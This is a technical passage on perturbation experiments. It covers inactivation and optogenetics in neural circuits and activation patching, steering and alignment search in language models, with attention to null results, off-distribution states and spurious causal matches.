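A calculation for perfect integrators shows how a population can matter even though accuracy does not fall. Suppose each population supplies half of the output. With one silenced, the other has to collect twice as much evidence to reach the same threshold. If the evidence has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1 at each step, and the threshold is $B$, then approximately

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu B}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{B}{\mu}\tanh(\mu B)$$

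In the study's units $B$ is 0.4/0.025, or 16, and silencing one population doubles it to 32.

| Motion strength | Correct, both active | Correct, one silenced | Steps, both active | Steps, one silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 60% | 69% | 252 | 970 |
| 0.128 | 84% | 96% | 211 | 580 |
| 0.512 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 78 | 156 |

Accuracy rises because the network waits for more evidence. A researcher who recorded only choices might conclude that the silenced population had been interfering with the task. The trained networks may not show this gain, since their outputs saturate and their trials end after 500 steps. But the calculation supports Bredenberg and colleagues' recommendation to measure reaction time as well as choice. In the 2021 preprint of their study, they add that the effects of inactivation vary considerably between tasks that the same circuit performs, so a null result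 on one task may not hold for another.

### Recovery through further training

In the simulations so far, the connections stayed fixed after training. When Bredenberg and colleagues let them keep changing, networks that had lost 30% of their integrating units regained their earlier accuracy in fewer than 500 trials, compared with a couple of thousand for the original learning. The value of $\alpha$ became positive again over the same period, which means the remaining units had rebuilt the two attractors. Relearning was probably fast because much of the original solution had survived. Silencing more units made it slower.

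When Bredenberg and colleagues silenced the units on a random half of the trials, as in many optogenetic experiments, the network still recovered, but much more slowly, taking longer than the original training. They suggest that connection changes that help when the units are silent may do harm when they are active, so the two kinds of trial pull learning in different directions.

These networks learned by a method that real neurons are unlikely to use. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a more realistic learning rule, in which each connection changes according to the activity of the two units it joins and a feedback signal about the choice. Networks that had lost 40% or 75% of their units again recovered much faster than they had first learned.

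### A bias that fades while the neurons stay silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, observed compensation in four monkeys when they silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in one hemisphere. Neurons in this area reflect the evidence for an upcoming eye movement. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first. All answered by looking at a left or right target. Three received muscimol, a drug that silences neurons directly. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to give neurons an inhibitory receptor, which they activated with another drug.

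In the first 100 trials of the first session, every monkey chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In most sessions this bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, or after about 30 minutes. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next. The fourth monkey showed no such trend, but the researchers varied its dose between sessions. Because dose strongly affected the bias, these changes could have hidden a gradual decline.

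Recordings showed that neurons in the area remained silent throughout each session, so the drug had not worn off. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at the end of the experiment, the monkeys still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side. The recovery was therefore specific to the trained decisions.

Two earlier studies had silenced LIP and found a very small bias or none. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and analysed the earliest trials separately. Averaging over many trials can by itself hide a large early effect. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and decays with a time constant of 150 trials, it averages 14.6 points over the first 100 trials but only 3 over the first 1,000.

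The monkeys recovered in about as many trials as the simulated networks, but this agreement means little, because the speed of learning in a simulation depends on a step size that the researcher chooses. Silencing units in the networks reduced sensitivity but barely changed bias, whereas the monkeys developed a clear bias and only inconsistent changes in sensitivity. The simulated networks had no separate hemispheres, but in the monkeys, as Jeurissen and colleagues point out, the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents evidence for both choices, which may explain why their sensitivity did not consistently fall.

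The monkey experiments also do not establish that relearning caused the recovery. Jeurissen and colleagues do not know which neurons took over or how. Recovery can depend on something other than the usual learning pathways. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues permanently silenced some inhibitory neurons in zebra finches, which disrupted the birds' song for about two months before it returned. According to a reviewer of a later version, *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* (2025), the recovery did not require a brain region usually considered critical for song learning. The researchers suggest that the song circuit may have stabilised its own activity instead.

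### When more inhibition speeds a decision

A perturbation may also have the opposite of the expected effect. In many models of decision-making, two groups of excitatory neurons, one for each choice, compete through inhibitory neurons. In *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*, Roach, Churchland and Engel (2023) found that increasing inhibition in such a model could make decisions either faster or slower.

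Inhibition allows each excitatory group to suppress the other, and it also restrains each group's tendency to excite itself. Roach and colleagues call a circuit competitive if the suppression between groups dominates and stabilising if the restraint does. Their main model follows one variable $S$ for each group, the fraction of a slow type of channel that the group's activity holds open:

$$\frac{dS_1}{dt} = -\frac{S_1}{\tau} + g\,(1 - S_1)\,\Phi(\alpha_1 S_1 + \alpha_2 S_2 + I)$$

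The equation for $S_2$ has the same form. Here $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds, $g$ is 0.641, and $\Phi$ converts input current into a firing rate. The coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are a group's total effects on itself and on the other group, including effects through inhibitory neurons. The current $I$ falls when inhibition increases.

If the evidence is evenly balanced, the circuit first approaches a state in which $S_1$ and $S_2$ have the same value $S$. It decides when a small difference between them grows. Subtracting one equation from the other near this state gives the rate at which the difference grows:

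$$\lambda = g\,(1 - S)\,\Phi'\,(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) - \frac{1}{\tau(1 - S)}$$

where $\Phi'$ is the slope of $\Phi$ at the current input. More inhibition lowers $S$. If $S$ is high, lowering it moves both groups away from saturation, and the difference grows faster. If $S$ is already low, lowering it further brings the neurons to the flat part of $\Phi$, where a difference in input barely changes their firing, and the difference grows more slowly. With the study's constants and $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ set to 0.31 for illustration, the time constant $1/\lambda$ is about 0.61 seconds at $S = 0.5$, 0.19 seconds at $S = 0.35$ and 0.42 seconds at $S = 0.2$.

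Roach and colleagues found this pattern when they stimulated all the inhibitory neurons in the model while it received evidence. When inhibition was initially low, the stimulation made decisions faster and less accurate, and the circuit reached a decision on more trials. When inhibition was initially high, all three effects reversed. The researchers then trained recurrent networks of 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory units on the same kind of decision. Stimulating the inhibitory units made these networks slower and more accurate and left more trials undecided, as the model predicts for the stabilising regime.

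The sign of the effect identifies the regime here because the model predicts when each sign should occur. Without such a model, a researcher who expected slower decisions and observed faster ones could not tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the circuit was in the other regime. Counting either result as support after the fact would make the hypothesis untestable. Even with the model, the sign does not show how the inhibitory neurons are wired, because both regimes occurred whether these neurons mainly targeted the excitatory group that shared their preferred choice, mainly targeted the opposing group, or targeted both equally.

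The same curve can also produce a null result. In the numerical example, strong inhibition that lowers $S$ from 0.5 to 0.18 leaves the time constant at about 0.6 seconds. Only testing intermediate doses would show that decisions first speed up and then slow down as inhibition increases.

### When a null result counts as evidence

How much a null result should change a researcher's mind depends on how likely it would be if the variable were in use:

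$$\frac{P(\text{unused} \mid \text{null})}{P(\text{used} \mid \text{null})} = \frac{P(\text{null} \mid \text{unused})}{P(\text{null} \mid \text{used})} \times \frac{P(\text{unused})}{P(\text{used})}$$

Suppose perturbing an unused variable gives a null result 95% of the time, and perturbing a used variable produces a detectable effect 90% of the time. A null result then multiplies the odds that the variable is unused by 9.5. If compensation or a poor measure reduces the 90% to 40%, a null result multiplies those odds by only about 1.6. To estimate these probabilities, researchers have to state in advance which measure should change, in which direction and by how much.

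The perturbation has to be large enough to produce the predicted effect. Sadeh, Silver and colleagues (2017) argue in *Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation* that testing whether inhibition stabilises cortex requires perturbing much of the inhibitory population. The test also needs enough trials. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% correct with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,090 trials with the perturbation and as many without. In the monkeys of Jeurissen and colleagues, most of the bias had disappeared long before that many trials had been run. With only the first 100 trials of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 12 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a null result could not exclude a 5-point fall. Pooling early trials from several sessions helps, but it helps less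 if compensation carries over between sessions.

The measure used affects how large an effect appears and how likely it is to be detected. In the parallel networks, decision time was more revealing than choice. Many modelling studies assign undecided trials a random choice, which can make circuits with different dynamics look the same, so Roach and colleagues count these trials separately.

Researchers also need to check what the perturbation did inside the system. In living tissue, its effects may spread beyond the target. UTHealth Houston's *Dragoi lab research provides new insight into cortical inactivation manipulations* (2021) describes an experiment in which inactivating one patch of cortex changed activity hundreds of microns away and increased some neurons' responses. The check should also include activity outside the directions that encode the task. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding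 dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) concludes that this activity can drive decisions.

If the latent variable never moved, the experiment has not tested whether the behaviour depends on it. If the variable moved and then returned, an attractor or other units may have restored it before the decision. A null result is the strongest evidence against dependence when the variable moved as far as intended and stayed there while the decision was forming, yet a sensitive measure of behaviour did not change.

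## Can an intervention produce the behaviour it seems to explain?

Even when a perturbation changes behaviour exactly as predicted, it may work through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in language models and other deep networks, where they can overwrite any internal state and use optimisation to find the change that produces the expected result.

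### Patching, steering and swapping

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) in a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Later layers don't feed back into earlier ones while the model computes a token, so a disturbance passes through the remaining layers once instead of evolving over time.

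In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activity of one component, such as an MLP layer, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting that component's activity with the stored values. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are.

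A whole component usually holds many variables, so researchers often patch only one direction of activity. With $v$ standing for a direction of length one, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the states in the two runs, the patched state is

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Steering needs no second run, because the researcher simply adds a chosen amount of a direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies this to a direction $d$ that separates one language from another:

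$$h' = h + \alpha\, \Delta\, d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along $d$, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 30, so the largest push is thirty times that distance. Random pushes of equal size control for general damage, but they do not show that the steered state is normal.

An interchange intervention copies a variable's value from one input's run into another's, in both an algorithm and the network, and the researcher compares the answers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers with a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. Copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 makes the algorithm answer 81 instead of 91. If the network uses the same variable, copying the matching part of its state should also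 make it answer 81.

### Searching for the variable

To carry out this swap, a researcher has to know where in the network the carry is. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, learns the location. It uses an invertible map $\mathcal{A}$, usually a rotation, to convert the state into new coordinates, and assigns some of them to the variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

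$$\hat h = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\Big((I - D)\,\mathcal{A}(h^{\text{trg}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h^{\text{src}})\Big)$$

The target state $h^{\text{trg}}$ comes from the run the researcher wants to change, and the source state $h^{\text{src}}$ comes from the run that supplies the new value. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros for the others. The formula takes the assigned coordinates from the source, keeps the target's other coordinates, and converts the result back into unit activities.

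The network's connections stay fixed. Training adjusts only $\mathcal{A}$, to make the answers after a swap match those of the algorithm:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{A}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\left(c^{(k)} \mid x^{(k)}, \hat h^{(k)}\right)$$

The researcher then tries new swaps. For swap $k$, the input is $x^{(k)}$, the algorithm's answer is $c^{(k)}$, and the network's answer is $\hat y^{(k)}$. The researcher calculates the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new swaps in which $\hat y^{(k)}$ equals $c^{(k)}$.

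Langdon and Engel fitted their latent circuit to activity and outputs, and only afterwards used it to predict the effects of perturbations. Alignment search instead fits its map to those effects. High accuracy on new swaps shows that the map generalises to them, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally computes the variable where the map places it, because training rewards any change that produces the right answers.

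### Leaving the circle

Swapping one coordinate can easily create an off-distribution state, one that the network does not reach in normal operation. Grant and colleagues begin with natural states that fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. If the source is $(r, 0)$ and the target is $(0, r)$, a patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives

$$\hat h = (r, r), \qquad \lVert \hat h \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

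Both original points lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched point is 41% further from the centre. If the natural states fill the disc evenly, about one random swap in ten lands outside the disc. If they lie only on the circle, almost every swap lands off the circle. Rotating the coordinates first makes no difference, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged.

Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem. In such a box, any natural value of one coordinate can occur with any natural values of the others. This is not true of correlated variables, and researchers often run experiments to separate them. In the two-unit memory, for example, A and B settle at the same value, and the test that shows that B is idle holds B at zero while A is at 0.96. The test is sound even though the network never reaches that combination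 on its own.

Grant and colleagues examined three methods to find out how common such departures are in practice. They applied two of them to Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open language model. The first was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average states of two conditions. The second was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features and then rebuilds the state from them. The third method, applied to a model with 7 billion parameters, was a version of alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to use for the variable.

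Grant and colleagues compared the altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. Reconstructing a state with the autoencoder was enough to shift it, even though the researchers had not tried to change any variable. They point out that such departures do not by themselves make a method's conclusions wrong.

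### When the departure matters

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it cannot affect the computation that a claim is about. The clearest case is a change $\delta$ that the next table of connections $W$ turns into zero:

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh + W\delta = Wh$$

The set of all such changes is the null space of $W$. An unusual magnitude can also be harmless, if later layers respond only to the variable's sign. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels in a layer's output may still alter individual terms in the sum, which would mislead a researcher studying those terms.

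A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is silent in normal operation but affects behaviour after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to demonstrate this. It receives a state with four numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, and has three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned} g_1 &= [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+ \\ g_2 &= [h_2 - 0.5]_+ \\ g_3 &= [h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4]_+ \end{aligned}$$

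The network assigns an input to class A if the score $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ is positive. Each class has two natural states. A researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the states of class B to see whether the network then classifies them as A.

| State | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
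| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states count as class A, but in the first, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this, and the intervention would seem to confirm that the difference carries the class.

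Moving the patched states to the nearest point between the two natural A states removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the departure caused it. The evidence is less clear than that, because the nearest point is the average of the two A states, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which has a score of zero even though the network never reaches it either.

In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$. The first two numbers are equal in every natural state, so they cancel, and the last two determine the output. The state $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives 1 and the state $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives −1. Copying only the second number of $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ into $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ produces $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, which gives −1, as if that number carried the signal. They consider such perfect cancellation unlikely in real networks, except where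 activity varies in few dimensions.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the first network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The network switches from A to C when the context value passes 0.75 with the first patched state, but only above 1.25 with any natural state. Tests at context values below 0.75 would give the expected answer every time and miss this difference.

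### Keeping the altered state in range

Grant and colleagues try to reduce these departures by adding a penalty to alignment search. For each swap, they find natural states with the variable values that the altered state is supposed to have. The average of these states, $h_{CL}$, serves as a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat h \rVert\, \lVert h_{CL} \rVert}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}_{CL}$$

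The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the coordinates assigned to variables, using artificial states from ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions was 0.007 after training on this penalty alone, compared with 0.032 after training on behaviour alone. Interchange accuracy was above 99% in both cases, but the penalty gave higher accuracy when they learned a map on one group of classes and tested it on another.

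Across 30 trained maps, those with a larger distance in training had lower accuracy on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. But the maps came from three different training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain some of this relation. The fitted slope was −0.34, so reducing the distance by 0.025 predicts less than one percentage point more accuracy. Grant and colleagues add that a smaller departure lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating them.

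*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how language models represent probability distributions. In the models' natural activity, the states for distributions with different means lie along a curve, so a straight line from one state to another leaves the curve. Steering in a straight line produced predictions far from the intended distribution, and steering along the curve kept them much closer.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activity of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, into thousands of local regions and steers the activity towards the centre of one. In most settings this worked better than adding a mean difference or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, on a language model's activity. Researchers can then use it to move a steered state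 back towards the natural range.

These methods mainly improve control over what a model writes. More fluent text after steering suggests that the intervention did less damage, but even an entirely natural state can provide little evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer.

### Directions that are dormant until patched

Makelov and colleagues had raised a related objection two years before Grant and colleagues. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

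$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal from input to output. Patching a run with an input of 1 from a run with an input of 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output from 1 to 5.

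The patch therefore produces exactly the right output without changing the unit that carries the signal. It measures a difference in the first unit and writes part of that difference into the second. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model's task is to name the recipient at the end of a sentence that first mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and then has John giving something to one of them. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used alignment search to find one direction for this signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it.

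The next table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in log-odds. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. The last column gives the share of trials on which the model chose the wrong name, which is the intended effect of the swap.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Name switched |
|---|---|---|
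| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that most of the effect in the MLP disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output. In the residual stream, they removed the part that three important attention heads do not read, and the effect remained. They also replaced the MLP's connections with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A search can therefore find an effective direction in a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

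Makelov and colleagues extend the argument to edits of a model's factual knowledge. These edits make a rank-one change to an MLP's connections, much like the change Langdon and Engel made in their recurrent network, and can work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that one-dimensional interventions could closely approximate many of these edits, and that the interventions stopped working without their null-space part. Changing a fact by editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact there.

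Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They apply the null-space test to the third unit of the small example, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a null-space part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test even though both groups accept it.

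Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find the variable, and note that the preference can fall by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three effects of this size would together reverse the answer. For the factual task, Wu and colleagues point out that each direction came from a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others.

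The reply is a good objection to the null-space test as a general criterion, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of the units in their small network depend on the choice of coordinates. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with the whole layer. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the entire MLP activity with its natural value from the other sentence, the model became slightly more confident in its original answer. The narrower patch had the opposite effect only because it combined part of one natural state with part of another. Wu and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that this MLP carries hardly any information about name position, so the two groups largely agree about GPT-2 and differ over how to describe what the search found.

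### Maps that do the computing

Restricting alignment search to rotations limits what it can find. Networks may represent some variables nonlinearly, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that maps with no limit on their flexibility can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task.

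Their proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different internal states, and that, for each possible answer, every layer has a state that leads to it. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, the map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs in a swap from their internal states, finds the answer the algorithm would give, and supplies a state that produces that answer, so the map does the computing that the researcher attributes to the network.

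In their experiments, flexible maps aligned the algorithm with networks even when the networks could not do the task. On the task with two names, the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random, untrained connections. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had failed to learn the task. In a small network for comparing pairs of inputs, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% before the network had been trained.

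One reply is to demand better generalisation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training. Testing on unseen names is a useful safeguard, but an ordinary test set would have missed the problem, because the same maps worked on new sentences with familiar names.

Another reply is to keep the maps linear unless there is a good reason not to. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though there are examples in smaller networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, as one would hope. But they also found linear maps that were more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that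 even a linear map can learn some of the task. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline for how much the map can do alone.

### A natural state can still mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that linear maps can produce a false match even when the altered state is an ordinary one. They imagine a model that tracks a subject's gender and its number separately. Let the first coordinate be −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and the second −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then $(-1, -1)$ and "the woman" is $(1, -1)$. A linear map can read gender with the weights $w = (1, 0)$ and write along $a = (1, 1)$:

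$$\hat h = h^{\text{trg}} + (w \cdot h^{\text{src}} - w \cdot h^{\text{trg}})\, a$$

Swapping the value from "the woman" into "the man" gives $(-1, -1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1)$, and the model continues with a plural verb, so gender appears to control the verb. A check for off-distribution states would not flag this result, because $(1, 1)$ is the normal state for "the women".

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. It pairs a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. A general linear map can do this because it reads with one set of weights and writes with another, like a low-rank network with separate encoding and embedding weights. A rotation must use the same weights for both. If the swap above used $(0.71, 0.71)$ to read and write, it would stop at $(0, 0)$, on the border between singular and plural. Rotations can also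 produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

The carry in addition is a more plausible variable than gender agreement in English verbs. Rotations fail to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of two-digit sums correctly. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the map slightly more flexible, in just two coordinates, the swaps changed the answers as expected from the algorithm. Yet the model still got 98.8% of sums right when they deleted those two coordinates, compared with 99.1% when they deleted nothing or deleted random pairs. The coordinates therefore contribute little to the model's answers, unless other parts compensate for the loss. They could also use the same carry signal to change the answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

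Removing the supposed variable is therefore a valuable addition to swapping it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also moved the state to many points in the two-coordinate plane and recorded the answer at each. For true subject-verb number agreement, the natural singular and plural states already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

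### Flashes of light and deliberate extremes

Optogenetics can also create unnatural states, because light opens the channels in all the labelled cells it reaches at almost the same moment. Suppose 100 neurons each fire ten times a second, independently. Together they produce about five spikes in any 5 milliseconds. A flash that makes every cell fire once in that time produces 100 spikes. A neuron that responds only to many simultaneous inputs may then fire, although the same cells never make it fire in ordinary activity.

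Such a flash can activate a hidden pathway in tissue and still produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Matching the average firing rate does not solve the problem, because each cell can fire at a normal rate but with abnormal timing relative to the others. Weaker or gradually increasing light reduces the synchrony. The experimenter can also record during stimulation and compare the cells' combined activity, not just each cell's rate, with activity on ordinary trials.

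Questions about stability, however, may require an unnatural state. The single-unit memory, A, normally rests near 0.96 or −0.96, and the researcher cannot tell from small fluctuations around those values how large a disturbance it can withstand. To find the boundary at zero, the researcher has to place the unit at values where it never rests and see which way it moves. With the same noise, a displacement ten times as large also needs only about a hundredth as many trials to measure with the same relative precision.

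The result applies only to displacements of that size. Near 0.96, a small disturbance in the single-unit memory shrinks with a time constant of about $1.2\tau$. At that rate, a unit placed at 0.05 would return to 0.9 in about $3.3\tau$, but it takes about $5.5\tau$ because it moves slowly near the boundary. A researcher who measured only the large displacement would underestimate how quickly the memory recovers from ordinary noise.

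## Does a network that fits neural recordings also predict optogenetic perturbations?

Researchers who fit a network to a brain usually have only recordings, and very different networks may reproduce those recordings equally well. Sourmpis and colleagues examined whether a few facts about cortical wiring narrow the choice of network. They fitted recurrent networks to spikes, first from circuits they had built themselves and then from mouse cortex, and tested the fitted networks on simulated optogenetic perturbations not used in the fitting.

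### Two circuits that recordings cannot separate

The problem is easiest to see with two areas, A and B, that are either both active on a trial (a hit) or both quiet (a miss). On the feedforward hypothesis, an outside input activates A with probability $p_0$, and A always activates B. On the recurrent hypothesis, each area has its own outside input, which arrives with probability $p_1$, and each area always activates the other. Both areas are then active if at least one input arrives:

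$$P(A=1, B=1) = 1 - (1-p_1)^2 = 2p_1 - p_1^2$$

This equals $p_0$ if $p_1 = 1 - \sqrt{1-p_0}$, and then no number of undisturbed trials can separate the hypotheses. Silencing B does separate them:

$$P_{\text{feedforward}}(A=1 \mid do(B=0)) = p_0, \qquad P_{\text{recurrent}}(A=1 \mid do(B=0)) = p_1$$

If half of all trials are hits, A remains active on 50% of trials under the feedforward hypothesis and 29% under the recurrent hypothesis.

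The two artificial circuits that Sourmpis and colleagues built from spiking neurons share this ambiguity. Areas A and B each have 250 neurons, 80% of them excitatory. The researchers trained both circuits to give each neuron the same average activity and to respond to the stimulus on half of the trials, with A starting after 4 milliseconds and B after 12. The recurrent circuit has connections from B to A, which the feedforward circuit lacks. A trial counts as a hit if the average firing rate in A exceeds 8 spikes per second. The definition leaves out B because light acts on B directly, so including it would change the hit rate trivially.

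The spiking circuits differ less under light than the calculation suggests. Silencing B does not change the feedforward circuit's hit rate, by design, and lowers the recurrent circuit's by only 3 percentage points. Detecting a drop this small from hits alone, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 4,350 trials with light and as many without. Sourmpis and colleagues therefore also compared how activity in A developed over time.

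### Fitting a network to the spikes

From each circuit they stored 2,000 trials, used half for fitting and kept the rest for testing. Each fitted network has 500 units, one for each simulated neuron. Training reduces two main errors. One is the squared difference between a unit's trial-averaged activity and that of its neuron. This error alone is inadequate, because a network that responded at half strength on every trial would have the same averages as one that responded fully on half of them. The other error therefore compares single trials:

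$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trial}} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{k} \sum_{t} \left\lVert T_k^t(\text{model}) - T_{\pi(k)}^t(\text{data}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $T_k^t$ lists the smoothed and normalised average activity of each area at time $t$ on trial $k$, and $\pi$ pairs each simulated trial with a recorded one. Taking the minimum over all pairings means the network has to produce the right mixture of hits and misses, but their order doesn't have to match the recording.

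Sourmpis and colleagues compared two main designs. The generic network, σRNN, has sigmoid units and allows any unit to excite or inhibit any other. The constrained network, bioRNN, has four additional features. It obeys Dale's law, so units representing excitatory neurons can only excite other units, and units representing inhibitory neurons can only inhibit them. Its inhibitory units connect only within their own area, as most inhibitory neurons in cortex do. A penalty removes unnecessary connections between areas. Its units emit all-or-nothing spikes when their voltage approaches a threshold.

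To enforce Dale's law, the researchers fix the sign of each unit's outgoing connections and train only their size, resetting any size that falls below zero. Spikes complicate training, which needs slopes to determine which way to change a connection, because the slope of an all-or-nothing output is zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore substitute an artificial slope near the threshold. Neither design includes information about whether the circuit has feedback from B to A.

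### The better fit fails under light

Sourmpis and colleagues activated B by injecting current into its excitatory units for 40 milliseconds around the stimulus, and silenced it by injecting current into its inhibitory units. They then measured the single-trial distance between A's activity in the fitted network and in the original circuit.

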